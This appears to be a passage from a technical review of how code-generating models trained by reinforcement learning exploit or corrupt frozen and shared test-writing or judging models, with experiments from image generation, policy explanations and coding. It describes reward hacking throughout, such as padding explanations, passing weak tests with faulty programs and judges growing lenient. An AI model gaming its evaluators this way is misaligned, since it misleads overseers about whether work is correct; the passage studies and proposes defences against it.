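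Outside evidence about correctness removes this obstacle. In the digit task, the researchers checked accepted answers and adjusted each update to make the known errors less likely. Correctness reached 97.2 per cent when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2 per cent when they checked a quarter of them. For a coder with a frozen tester, the equivalent would be to check some of the programs that pass the tester's tests, using a reference solution or human-written tests.

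This theory assumes that tests never reject correct programs, but model-written tests are often invalid and do reject them. The condition for *q* to grow still holds among accepted programs, but total correctness also depends on how many correct programs the tests reject.

### Shared and frozen judges in image generation

Chen and Pan measured exploitation and rewriting in a matched experiment on image generation rather than code. Their main model, Scale-RAE, generates a picture and then judges whether it matches the prompt. The reward is the score the model gives to the word "Yes" as its verdict.

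In one condition the judge used the weights being trained, and in the other it used the original weights. Everything else was the same, including which parts of the generator could learn and their capacity. The researchers ran each condition with five random seeds. They measured the results with GenEval and DPG-Bench, two benchmarks of how well pictures match their prompts, and with three outside scoring models not used in training.

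They also tested the judge. Before training, they assembled 300 prompts, each with one matching picture and one mismatched picture, and stored the pictures in the model's internal representation. At every checkpoint, they measured how reliably the judge scored matching pictures above mismatched ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test set never changed, so a drop in the result could come only from a change in the judge.

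| Measure | Frozen judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in GenEval, in points | −7.6 | −9.4 |
| Change in DPG-Bench, in points | −3.0 | −3.9 |
| Ranking accuracy on the fixed probe (0.812 before training) | 0.812 | 0.630 |
| Gap between the rise in self-score and the change in outside scores, range over seeds | 1.93 to 2.99 | 4.85 to 6.51 |

The frozen judge could not become more lenient, so its 7.6-point loss came from exploitation. With the shared judge, the probe shows that rewriting occurred as well, since all five seeds lost ranking accuracy, ending between 0.610 and 0.669. The judge did worst on pictures that nearly fitted the prompt, where its accuracy fell to 0.585. Those pictures are the most similar to a program that fails only on even-length lists.

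Taken at face value, freezing the judge reduced the 9.4-point drop on GenEval by 1.8 points, or about a fifth. That difference is weak evidence by itself, because twice the standard error of the starting model's GenEval score is 2.7 points. The last row of the table gives stronger evidence. It shows the rise in the model's own score minus the change in the outside scores, both in standard deviations. This gap was larger in every shared run than in any frozen run. If sharing made no difference, that would happen by chance once in 252 experiments.

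Most of the benchmark loss remained because the original judge already missed some kinds of error that the generator could produce. The pictures stayed typical of the starting model's output, without becoming strange or repetitive, but they departed from the prompt in small ways. A cat looked at the viewer instead of out of the window, and a white truck became a van. Faulty median programs are likewise ordinary, well-formed code that the coder was already writing before training.

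A penalty for moving away from the starting model was a poor substitute for better judging. The exploitable pictures were already typical of the starting model, so a penalty on unusual output did not single them out. When Chen and Pan tried a range of penalty strengths, the settings that allowed the model to learn left it with lower outside scores, and the stronger settings suppressed learning.

A control experiment shows that self-reward does not always cause this damage. Its reward instead measured how well the model could restore a picture after noise was added. GenEval changed by only 0.3 points with a frozen scorer and 0.2 with a shared one, although the pictures became much less varied. Sharing weights therefore did harm only when the generator could exploit the reward in this way.

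The researchers then tried to repair the training by letting the judge change with the generator for 250 steps and then freezing it. This removed 89 per cent of the extra gap that sharing had caused, but the GenEval score still fell from 49.5 to 44.9. It rose to 54.4 when they also replaced the judge's score with that of the three outside models on one picture in 16, which supplied information the judge lacked.

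Freezing the judge helped more in the instruction-following experiments of Dash and colleagues than in the image experiments. The benchmark score stayed near its starting level instead of collapsing, though the frozen run was only half as long. The reward may explain part of the difference. The image experiments used a score that can keep rising, so the generator could always gain by exploiting a blind spot further, whereas the instruction-following experiments used a checklist, which has a maximum score.

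Unit-test rewards also have a maximum. Once every program for a problem passes, that problem no longer drives training, which limits exploitation in a way the image reward did not. The distinction between exploiting the judge and rewriting it applies to code, but the four-to-one split between them does not, because it depends on the judge's original blind spots, the kind of reward and the length of training. Even the frozen image judge became less reliable during training, as its verdicts agreed less and less with the outside scores.

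### Which faults in a fixed verifier do damage

Some kinds of error in a frozen tester do far more harm than others. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared them on a non-programming task with a computable true score for every answer. A 4-billion-parameter model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked a request, citing features such as the user's role or earlier violations. Because the policy is a small program with 124,416 possible inputs, the researchers could work out exactly which features determined each decision.

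They trained the model for 150 steps against an exact verifier and against several deliberately faulty ones, and also scored every answer with the exact verifier. The true score was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs. The last column gives the closest analogy in a test suite, which the experiment did not measure.

| Fixed verifier | True score after training | Nearest equivalent in code |
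|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | Valid tests that catch every fault |
| Ignores irrelevant features in an explanation | 0.667, 0.639 | A suite with a blind spot |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 | A suite that every program passes |
| Misreads each feature with a probability of 15 per cent | 0.678, 0.648 | Tests with random wrong answers |
| Lacks one rule of the policy | 0.875, 0.840 | A suite with errors that seldom change which program scores higher |

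The verifier that ignored irrelevant features gave a full score to any explanation that cited enough features to settle the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. In the first run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The model could have done better, since training with the exact reward brought the same starting model to an average of 0.871.

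Checking only the decision failed for a different reason. The model almost always stated the decision correctly, so all its answers earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning. The same happens to a coder when its frozen tester writes tests as easy as the median of [7].

The verifier that lacked a rule often gave the wrong score, but it usually ranked a better explanation above a worse one. Training with it worked about as well as training with the exact reward, because GRPO and similar methods compare answers within a group. By the same reasoning, one unfair test that every program fails doesn't harm the comparison, but a suite that gives correct and faulty programs the same score does.

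Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of failure from how often a verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high or too low. At the same rate of ranking errors, verifiers that scored too high did more damage. A developer could run a similar check on a frozen tester before training, using programs known to be correct or faulty.

The size of the damage was much harder to predict. Compared with the exact reward, the damage from the verifier that ignored padding was 0.218 in the original runs, but only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten later runs with other software, models and settings. It exceeded two standard errors in seven of those ten. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including the model's numerical precision and the number of weights they trained, but none accounted for it.

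### Frozen testers as the reward for code

Two experiments used frozen testers to train coders, and both had encouraging results. In the CURE paper, Wang and colleagues took a 4-billion-parameter tester they had already trained and used its tests as the reward for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a coder more than three times its size. For comparison, they trained the same coder with the dataset's labelled tests. Both runs lasted 150 steps.

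They describe the improvements as "comparable" on all three of their measures. These were the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt, the accuracy of the tests it wrote, and the share of problems it solved when it wrote 16 programs and used 16 of its own tests to choose among them. On held-out CodeContests problems, only 72.2 per cent of the tester's tests were valid, compared with 43.6 per cent for the model it was trained from. CURE's formula explains how a coder can still learn when some of the tests are wrong.

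The result shows that a small frozen tester can replace labelled tests for 150 steps. It is weak evidence about exploitation, because Wang and colleagues report accuracy only at the end of the run. Correctness may still have been rising then, or it may have peaked earlier and begun to fall, as it did in the bandits that started with 30 per cent of accepted responses wrong.

*ATGen* compares three frozen testers as the source of reward for a Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct coder. One was ATGen's own 7-billion-parameter tester, trained by reinforcement learning. The others were UTGen, an earlier model of the same size trained on a fixed set of examples, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without special training. At the end of training, the coder solved 14.00 per cent of problems on its first attempt with ATGen's tester, compared with 5.33 and 5.66 per cent with the other two.

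All three testers were frozen, so the difference must come from the tests they wrote. In a separate evaluation in the same paper, each tester saw a buggy program and tried to expose the bug. The results below suggest what mattered. The last column is the second divided by the first.

| Tester | Valid tests | Tests that are valid and expose the bug | Share of valid tests that expose the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
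| ATGen (7B) | 74.4% | 37.0% | 50% |
| UTGen (7B) | 31.8% | 16.2% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.6% | 14.4% | 54% |

A valid test was about equally likely to expose the bug whichever model wrote it. ATGen's advantage was that it wrote more than twice as many valid tests. The weaker testers may have written valid tests mainly for easier problems, where bugs are also easier to expose, so they may be worse at exposing bugs than this comparison suggests. Even so, the coder was most likely better because correct programs failed fewer tests by mistake.

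The reward curves fit this explanation. The total reward was the average of three scores, one for the share of tests passed and two for correct formatting. With the untrained Qwen tester, the total levelled off at about 0.7 within the first 50 steps. By then both formatting scores were perfect, so the coder's programs were passing only about a tenth of the tests. After step 50, the pass rate stayed low and flat with UTGen's tests and was substantially higher with ATGen's.

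Easier tests could also have produced the higher reward curve, but the final scores make that less likely because the coder with the higher reward also solved more problems. Exploitation could still have occurred alongside the improvement, as in the median example.

*ATGen* does not give the total length of these runs or the coder's score before training, so it is unclear whether the two weaker testers helped the coder at all. Its curves plot reward, not correctness. Neither *ATGen* nor the CURE paper counts how many wrong programs passed the frozen tester's tests, and neither includes a run in which the same tester shared the coder's weights. Code therefore has no equivalent of the image experiment's comparison between 7.6 and 9.4 points.

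## How a fixed tester falls behind an improving coder

A fixed tester can be good enough at the start of training and inadequate by the end because the coder's programs change. This staleness takes two forms. In saturation, nearly every program passes, so the tests give the coder almost nothing to learn from. In miscalibration, the tester misses a growing share of the remaining faults. Saturation can be detected from the training record, which shows how often every program in a group passes, but the record cannot show which of the accepted programs are wrong.

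### Saturation

Under GRPO, a group of programs provides no training signal when they all earn the same reward. In a group of eight, if each program independently passes the whole suite with probability *p*, all eight pass with probability *p*⁸. At a pass rate of 95 per cent, this happens in about 66 per cent of groups.

The last column of the table applies this to 256 problems, the number Wang and colleagues used per training step in *Code-A1*. It assumes a program earns 1 for passing the whole suite and 0 otherwise.

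| Pass rate | Groups in which all eight pass | Groups with mixed results, out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 254 |
| 80% | 17% | 213 |
| 90% | 43% | 146 |
| 95% | 66% | 86 |
| 99% | 92% | 20 |

Real training wastes more groups than this, because some problems are easier than others. If half the problems have a pass rate of 100 per cent and the other half 90, the average is still 95, but every program passes in about 72 per cent of groups. Doubling the number of programs sampled per problem from eight to 16 would lower the 66 per cent to 44.

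The few groups with mixed results can also mislead the coder. When seven programs pass and one fails, GRPO gives the failing program an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. If the seven share a fault and the test's expected output is their wrong answer, the update penalizes the only correct program most.

Saturation does no harm if the programs are correct, but weak tests can produce it too early. *EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 64 programs per problem from eight open models, then strengthened each problem's tests over three rounds. The share of programs that passed every test fell from 43.80 to 31.22 per cent, although the programs stayed the same. After discarding problems that more than 60 of the 64 programs solved or that had fewer than five useful tests, 18,803 problems remained with the original tests and 21,642 with the strengthened ones. The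 two pass rates are not strictly comparable because the set of problems grew, and some of the new tests may be invalid.

A flat reward curve alone does not establish saturation. In *ATGen*, reward levelled off while the coder's programs passed only about a tenth of an untrained tester's tests.

### Miscalibration

Discriminating power, the chance that a valid test fails a wrong program, depends on which wrong programs the coder writes. If a share *w*ₖ of the faulty programs have fault *k*, and a test catches that fault with probability *d*ₖ, then

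discriminating power = Σ *w*ₖ *d*ₖ.

Freezing the tester fixes *d*ₖ, the probability that it catches fault *k*, but training the coder changes *w*ₖ, how common that fault is. Training removes the faults with a high *d*ₖ fastest, so those that remain are the ones the tester rarely or never catches.

Suppose a coder writes programs to find the median of a list. Of these, 40 per cent are correct, 30 per cent crash, 20 per cent return the larger of the two middle numbers on even-length lists, and 10 per cent delete repeated values before finding the median. Half of the frozen tester's lists have even length, and none contains a repeated value. The table uses the same idealised training step as before, which doubles the weight of a program that passes every test relative to one that fails them all.

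| Steps | Average reward | Correct | Crashing | Wrong on even lengths | Wrong on repeated values | Discriminating power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 67% |
| 2 | 81% | 59.3% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 45% |
| 4 | 92% | 70.3% | 3.3% | 8.8% | 17.6% | 26% |
| 8 | 99% | 77.9% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 19.5% | 7% |
| Limit | 100% | 80.0% | 0% | 0% | 20.0% | 0% |

Training with this tester is worthwhile because correctness doubles. But the tester catches two-thirds of faulty programs before training and only 7 per cent after eight steps, so a developer who evaluated it only before training would overestimate how many it catches later. By then almost every program passes, which leads to saturation.

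*Code-A1* gives a real example of a similar fault. The task was to find every distinct set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target. The coder's early solution could return the same set twice when the list contained many repeated values, yet it passed both the human-written tests and the untrained tester's tests. The tester wrote lists that exposed the fault, such as [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1], only after training.

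Research on agents suggests that the mix of errors shifts during training. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to act in four simulated environments, including an online shop and a science laboratory. They collected failed attempts from early, middle and late training, had another model diagnose each one, and plotted similar diagnoses close together. In the shopping and search tasks, the clusters moved substantially. In the household and science tasks, they overlapped more, but the most common failures still changed. The evidence is a visual comparison of plots, so it does not measure the size of the shift.

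The ECHO system trains both an agent and a critic that advises it on how to improve an attempt. The critic does not set the agent's reward. Freezing the critic lowered the 4-billion-parameter agent's score on the science tasks from 82.88 to 68.58, below the 79.14 it reached with ordinary GRPO and no critic. On the shopping tasks, the score fell from 90.03 to 83.60, still slightly above the 82.37 without a critic.

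These drops may overstate the effect of staleness, because the frozen critic also had less training than the other critic. The shopping run gives clearer evidence of staleness, because the agent with the frozen critic did well early on and then improved more slowly than the agent whose critic kept learning.

### Why a cached suite is more exposed

A cached suite and a frozen live tester have the same blind spots on average, but the cached suite makes chance omissions permanent. Suppose a tester includes a repeated value in one list out of ten, and each suite has five tests. A cached suite will then contain no such list on 59 per cent of problems (0.9⁵). A live tester generates new tests each time a problem comes up. After three passes through the problems, as in *Code-A1*, the chance that a problem has never had such a test is 21 per cent. After ten passes it is 0.5 per cent.

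The cached suite and the live tester test for the fault equally often overall, but the cached suite tests for it on every pass for 41 per cent of problems and never for the rest, while the live tester spreads its tests over all of them. If the coder tends to delete repeated values across many problems, penalties on some may correct the fault on the others, because all problems train the same weights. But tests on other problems will not correct a fault that is specific to one problem.

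A live tester that reads the programs can also adapt its tests to the coder's current mistakes without changing its weights, though the programs may mislead it. If the tester never generates inputs with repeated values, writing new tests does not help catch bugs that only those inputs expose.

Live testing takes more compute than using a cached suite, because the tester must generate tests throughout training. A developer can also check a cached suite's expected outputs once, before training begins.

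### The decay of a frozen image judge

The clearest measurement of miscalibration comes from image generation. Chen and Pan froze the judge in their self-judging image model and trained the generator for 2,000 steps. At five checkpoints, they measured the Spearman rank correlation between the judge's scores for the generator's current pictures and the average scores from three outside models. This correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

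The median correlation over five runs fell from 0.76 to 0.18. It declined at every checkpoint as the generator moved further from its starting point, and all five runs ended lower than they began. The judge's accuracy on the fixed set of pictures from before training did not change, so a developer who checked it only on that set would have missed the decline.

A correlation can also fall because the ranked items have become more alike and so harder to order. That probably explains little of this decline, because the pictures kept about 91 per cent of their original diversity. The outside models could also have become less reliable on the new pictures, but human raters agreed with them. When raters had a preference, they chose the original model's picture as the better match to the prompt 68 per cent of the time.

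Chen and Pan then tested whether retraining the judge on its own labels would restore its agreement with the outside models. They ran five training rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, they trained the judge on its labels for the generator's latest pictures and froze it again. Agreement recovered to a peak of 0.50 after the first retraining but only 0.19 after the fourth, and it declined again within every round. These figures are medians of three runs.

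The judge's labels contain the errors that the refresh should remove. If the judge accepts a van when the prompt asked for a truck, it labels the picture a match and then trains on that label.

A fixed reward model (a network that scores answers) caused similar damage in mathematics. In *Cooper* (2025), the accuracy of a model trained against one fell from 58 per cent to below 52 per cent on the MATH500 benchmark around step 120, while its reward rose close to the maximum of 1. When the reward model was trained alongside it, accuracy ended at 58.05 per cent and the reward stayed around 0.5.

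Chen and Pan note that even a fully separate fixed judge can become outdated, so the same risk applies to code testers, though they may become outdated at a different rate.

### Weaker evidence from code

In *Code-A1*, Wang and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter coder with several cached test suites and compared the results with those from live co-training, in which the tester keeps learning and writing new tests. The scores are percentages on three coding benchmarks.

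| Source of the tests | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.42 | 60.87 | 29.34 | 51.21 |
| Cached, original tester | 69.68 | 63.66 | 32.85 | 55.40 |
| Cached, fine-tuned tester | 71.49 | 64.24 | 32.93 | 56.22 |
| Cached, human-written | 71.15 | 63.30 | 34.23 | 56.23 |
| Cached, co-trained tester | 71.67 | 64.42 | 34.17 | 56.75 |
| Live co-training | 72.69 | 63.33 | 34.82 | 56.95 |

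The best cached suite gave 97 per cent of the improvement from live co-training, a difference of 0.20 points, and did better on MBPP+. The gap between the original tester's cached suite and the co-trained tester's was larger, at 1.35 points. When the co-trained tester wrote tests live but could not see the programs, the coder averaged 55.00, less than with any of the cached suites.

Wang and colleagues do not report repeated training runs. Averaging over 32 answers per problem reduces sampling noise but not variation between training runs, so a difference of 0.20 points could easily be chance. Training also lasted only 111 steps, which may be too short for a cached suite to go stale. The live tester differed from the cached suites in more than timing, because it also learned during training and used tests that earlier programs had failed. A cleaner experiment would compare a frozen tester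 that keeps writing new tests with a cached suite from the same tester.

In a second comparison, *Code-A1* examines whether an improved coder needs an improved tester. A 3-billion-parameter coder writes 16 programs per problem, the tester writes 16 test suites from the problem statement alone, and the program that passes the most tests is taken as the answer.

| Tester choosing among the programs | Original coder | Improved coder |
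|---|---|---|
| None | 60.84 | 66.15 |
| Original | 65.13 | 67.45 |
| Co-trained | 65.82 | 67.81 |
| Gain from using the co-trained tester | 0.69 | 0.36 |

The co-trained tester's advantage over the original tester was smaller with the improved coder (0.36 points) than with the original coder (0.69 points). If the original tester had fallen behind, the advantage should have grown. Wang and colleagues conclude that the original tester cannot fully exploit the improved coder, but these numbers do not show a widening gap.

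The gains may have shrunk only because the improved coder makes fewer mistakes. Choosing among its programs adds less with either tester, as the original tester's benefit falls from 4.29 points to 1.30 and the co-trained tester's falls from 4.98 to 1.66. The co-trained tester's relative lead grows slightly, from 16 to 28 per cent, but without repeated runs, differences this small cannot show whether the original tester has fallen behind.

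### Locking the tester after a warm-up

One remedy is to let the tester adapt during early training, when the coder changes quickly, and then freeze it. Chen and Pan did this with their image judge, which they froze after 250 steps. The frozen copy takes little extra memory because it stores only the judge's adapter and reuses the underlying model.

During the warm-up, however, the generator's updates can change the judge. The judge's accuracy on the fixed set of pictures fell by 0.056, about a third as much as when it kept changing throughout. The warm-up only slightly reduced the drop in the outside scores, which fell by 0.54 standardised units, compared with 0.58 when the judge was frozen from the start. GenEval fell less with the warm-up than with the fully frozen judge, but those two results come from separate parts of the study.

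The coder's updates do not change a code tester that has its own weights, so to warm it up, the developer would have to train it on the coder's early programs before freezing it. Like any other frozen tester, it can then fall behind as the coder improves, so the warm-up only delays the problem.

### Refreshing the tester on a schedule

A scheduled refresh repeats the adaptation at intervals. For a separate code tester, it could work as follows:

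1. Pause the coder's training and collect its latest programs.
2. Label each program correct or faulty using evidence from outside the loop, such as human-written tests or comparison with a reference solution on many inputs.
3. Pick out the faulty programs that the tester's current tests accept.
4. Train the tester on these and on older labelled programs, rewarding tests that correct programs pass and faulty ones fail.
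5. Check the tester on labelled programs that it has not trained on, freeze it, and resume training the coder.

The tester has to train on recent programs because, as *ATGen* points out, a fixed collection of bugs limits how difficult its tests can become. Older examples matter too, because without them the tester might forget how to catch faults that the coder could reintroduce. Dash and colleagues likewise trained their instruction-following judge on both labelled examples and recent answers.

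The source of the labels determines whether a refresh helps. At the end of the miscalibration example, 80 per cent of programs are correct, 20 per cent delete repeated values, and all of them pass the test suite. If the tester supplies the labels, it marks every program as correct. A test with a repeated value then fails a fifth of the programs labelled correct, so training discourages the test that the suite lacks. If a reference solution supplies the labels, training rewards the same test.

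Labels based on agreement among the coder's own programs would work here, because four programs in five give the right answer, but they would fail if most programs shared the fault. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise warns that updating an evaluator together with the policy, without outside grounding, can make both converge on the same shortcuts.

When an agent and its critic share weights, rewards can inflate even if the critic's training labels are sound. *CAFE* (2026), a training method for search agents, alternates between training the agent and training its critic. It labels the critic's feedback by outcome, preferring feedback that preceded a successful recovery to feedback from a matched failure. But the agent and critic are the same model, so training either one changes the other. Dash and colleagues added their penalty on approvals because better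 training examples alone do not fully stop reward inflation when the weights are shared.

Retraining the tester corrects its errors late, even when the new data are well labelled. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes this delay for reward models that developers retrain between rounds. By the time retraining corrects an error, the policy has already moved towards it and may be moving on to new errors that the latest training data do not cover. More frequent retraining shortens the delay but requires more labels and compute. The paper instead changes the policy's training to penalise answers that the reward model overrates, before a later round can reinforce them.

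The experiment by Ruan and colleagues gives an idea of how much renewing a cached suite helps and how much computation it adds. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen coder separately on each version of their tests. Its average benchmark score was 44.8 before training, 46.6 with the original tests, and 47.2, 48.5 and 49.0 after one, two and three rounds of strengthening. The average number of tests per problem rose from about 11 to 35, so scoring a program took roughly three times as many test runs. Each problem also needed 64 sample programs.

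These results are better evidence for stronger tests than for refreshing tests during training, because the tests were strengthened only before the coder's training began. The later versions also contained more problems, and Ruan and colleagues do not report repeated runs.

Another weakness is that they discarded any test that fewer than 10 per cent of the sample programs passed, on the grounds that it was probably wrong. This removes many invalid tests, but also valid tests for mistakes that nearly every model makes.

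### Outside scoring of a small share of outputs

Chen and Pan left the locked judge as it was and used the outside models to score about one picture in 16. The full version of their method chooses these pictures by drift. At each step, the generator produces 12 pictures for one prompt. Both the locked judge and the version that is still changing with the generator score them, and the controller tracks how far the two sets of scores differ. When the difference is high compared with the previous 200 steps, the outside models score the three pictures that the changing judge overrates most. They set the threshold so that this happens on about a quarter of steps, which works out to one picture in 16.

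From the differences between the outside scores and the locked judge's, the controller also learns how to correct the rewards of the other pictures.

The GenEval score was 49.5 before training. In the third and fourth rows of the table, the locked judge also scored several noisy versions of each picture. This technique has no obvious equivalent for programs.

| Outside scoring | GenEval after training | Seconds per step |
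|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 2.51 |
| One picture in 16, fixed schedule | 54.4 | 2.64 |
| One in 16, fixed schedule, with noisy versions | 58.5 | 2.88 |
| One in 16, triggered by drift, with noisy versions | 60.2 | 2.91 |
| Every picture | 51.5 | 7.43 |

Most of the improvement came from having some outside scores. Choosing when and where to use them added 1.7 points at a rate of one in 16 and 3.4 points at one in 64, so careful selection matters more when outside scores are scarce. The full method took 16 per cent longer per step than using no outside scores, while scoring every picture took almost three times as long.

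Scoring every picture also gave a worse result than scoring one in 16, probably because the generator began to exploit the outside models. The scores those models gave rose far more than in the other runs, while the GenEval score rose only two points above the starting model's. Outside judges are fixed too, so training hard against them also exposes their blind spots.

A separate code tester would need a different trigger, because it has no second version that changes with the coder. A developer could detect saturation from the share of groups in which every program passes, but detecting miscalibration would require checking a random sample of accepted programs against outside evidence. With 256 problems and eight programs each, one in 16 is 128 programs per step. If 20 per cent of accepted programs were faulty, an estimate from 128 of them would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage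 points. A rise in the estimated share of faulty programs could then trigger more checks or an early refresh.

The checks need inputs that don't come from the tester, as well as reliable expected outputs. A reference solution gives the right median for any list, but if every list comes from a tester that never repeats a value, the programs that delete repeated values will pass the check too.

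## Training the tester on its own objective

A tester that keeps learning can adapt to the coder's changing mistakes, but its reward must not rise when its tests get easier. Useful tests are both valid and discriminating, and if the reward measures only one of these properties, training can make the other worse.

### Why simple rewards fail

Of the eight median programs, three are correct, three fail on even-length lists and two crash. Suppose a tester writes four tests for them. The table shows whether every correct program passes each test, what share of all the programs fail it, and its reward under CURE, whose formula comes later in this section.

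| Test | Correct programs pass | Share of programs that fail | CURE's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of [7] is 7 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Median of [1, 3, 2, 5] is 2.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 5 |
| Median of [1, 3, 2, 5] is 3 | 0 | 0.625 | −3 |
| Median of [1, 3, 2, 5] is 99 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rewarding the tester for making programs fail favours the impossible answer, 99, which the tester can give without working out a median. Rewarding it for tests that correct programs pass rules this out, but a correct answer earns the same reward for the easy list as for the demanding one. Training then favours the easy list because the tester gets its answer right more often. If the tester answers correctly for 99 per cent of one-element lists and 80 per cent of four-element lists, the easy test earns 0.99 on average and the demanding one 0.80.

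Hard inputs make expected outputs less reliable. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, tried two prompts on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 170 faulty programs that already passed at least half of their tests. When the model wrote tests from the problem description alone, 26 per cent of its inputs triggered the bug and 57 per cent of its expected outputs were right. When it read the faulty program and tried to break it, 40 per cent of its inputs triggered the bug and 41 per cent of its expected outputs were right. The share of tests that both triggered the bug and had the right expected output rose only from 13.5 to 14.7 per cent.

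A bonus for branch coverage, the share of a program's branches that a test runs, may not be enough to stop a tester from favouring easy inputs. In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small tester for tests that a correct program passes, with a bonus proportional to coverage. The tester favoured ordinary inputs and missed many boundary cases. They then made the bonus grow exponentially with coverage, so that covering the last branches adds the most. With a steepness parameter of 2, for example, going from 90 to 100 per cent coverage adds 0.21 to the bonus, compared with 0.10 under the proportional version, while going from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.09.

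Combining a reward for validity with one for discrimination works better. *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) describes UTRL, a system that scores whole test suites. Its discrimination reward is the share of sampled programs that fail at least one valid test. Invalid tests do not affect this reward, so the tester is not penalised for writing them. Without a validity reward, more than half the tests were invalid; adding one kept the share below 35 per cent.

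UTRL's validity reward divides the number of valid tests by at least 12, so a suite with one valid test gets a twelfth of the full reward. Rewarding the share of tests that are valid would give a suite containing one trivial test a score of 100 per cent. When Lee and colleagues tried this, the suites shrank to a few trivial tests.

A stricter rule rewards a test only if a reference solution passes it and a particular wrong program fails it. Trivial and impossible tests cannot earn this reward, but a weak tester seldom writes a test that does. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no success, and these groups give GRPO no training signal. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost nothing for long periods under this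 rule.

Their method, TCS, therefore begins by rewarding any test that agrees with the reference solution. It switches to the stricter rule once about three-quarters of the tests are valid, which took 200 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40 for a 7-billion-parameter one. After training, the larger model solved 24.1 per cent of problems on the TACO programming benchmark when it wrote one program for each. Writing 16 programs and choosing among them with its own tests raised this to 35.4 per cent. Before training, the same procedure raised the score only from 14.4 to 18.7 per cent. TCS trains one model to write both programs and tests, so the larger gain after training may come partly from having better programs to choose from.

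### CURE's objective

CURE's reward comes from the condition, given earlier, under which a large test suite favours correct programs. Wang and colleagues write *p*ᵤ for the probability that a test is valid, *p*₀₁ for the probability that a wrong program passes a valid test, and *p*₀₀ for the probability that a wrong program passes an invalid test.

Take one correct program, one wrong program and one randomly drawn test. Let *X* be 1 if only the correct program passes, −1 if only the wrong one does, and 0 if they tie. Under the earlier assumptions, the correct program passes exactly the valid tests, so *X* is 1 with probability *p*ᵤ(1 − *p*₀₁) and −1 with probability (1 − *p*ᵤ)*p*₀₀. The average of *X* is

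μ = *p*ᵤ(1 − *p*₀₁) − (1 − *p*ᵤ)*p*₀₀.

The earlier condition requires μ to be positive, and its size determines how many tests the suite needs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded quantities is likely to fall below its average. Wang and colleagues use it to show that, with *m* independent tests and a positive μ, the correct program outscores the wrong one with probability at least

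1 − exp(−μ²*m*/8).

For a probability of 95 per cent, *m* must be about 24/μ². The table compares two testers whose tests are equally accurate.

| | Stronger tester | Weaker tester |
|---|---|---|
| Valid tests, *p*ᵤ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong program passes an invalid test, *p*₀₀ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong program passes a valid test, *p*₀₁ | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| μ | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Tests for 95 per cent, by the bound | about 113 | about 6,700 |
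| Tests for 95 per cent, calculated exactly | 6 | about 85 |

A reward for accuracy alone would give these testers the same score, although the weaker one needs many times more tests. The last row shows that the bound greatly overstates the number of tests needed. Xu and colleagues prove a similar bound with a 2 in place of the 8. That change alone would cut the number to a quarter, but they also pessimistically assume that a wrong program passes every invalid test.

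All these numbers assume that a wrong program has the same independent chance of passing each test, which is false when the tester has a blind spot. Suppose 40 per cent of wrong programs pass every valid test and the rest fail every one. The average *p*₀₁ is still 0.4, but for a program in the blind spot it is 1 and μ is −0.02, so adding tests makes that program more likely to win.

CURE estimates μ for each test from the table of passes and failures and uses the estimate as the test's reward. If all the correct programs pass the test, its reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails the test, its reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it. In the median example, the only test with a negative reward is the one whose expected output is the upper middle number, which is the same mistake that three programs make.

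CURE's reward can also favour a difficult input, even when the tester sometimes gets the answer wrong. Suppose the tester gets 80 per cent of four-element lists right and gives the upper middle number for the rest. A test on such a list earns 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 3 = 3.4 on average, compared with about 2 for [7]. But if the tester's accuracy on four-element lists falls below about 62 per cent, [7] earns more.

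Wang and colleagues compared this reward with the simpler one that gives 1 to any test that all the correct programs pass. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps with each.

| | Simple reward | CURE's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs pass valid tests, *p*₀₁ | 42.2% | 36.5% |
| Wrong programs pass invalid tests, *p*₀₀ | 14.7% | 9.1% |

If 80 per cent of the tests were valid in both cases, μ would be 0.43 with the simple reward and 0.49 with CURE's. The number of tests needed for 95 per cent, according to the bound, would then fall from about 128 to 100. This is a moderate improvement, and the tests were still useful after 100 steps with the simple reward.

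CURE gives the tester its own objective, but the same model writes both programs and tests, and training updates it for each role in turn. The coder's updates can therefore also change the tests, though the tester's reward discourages drift towards easy tests.

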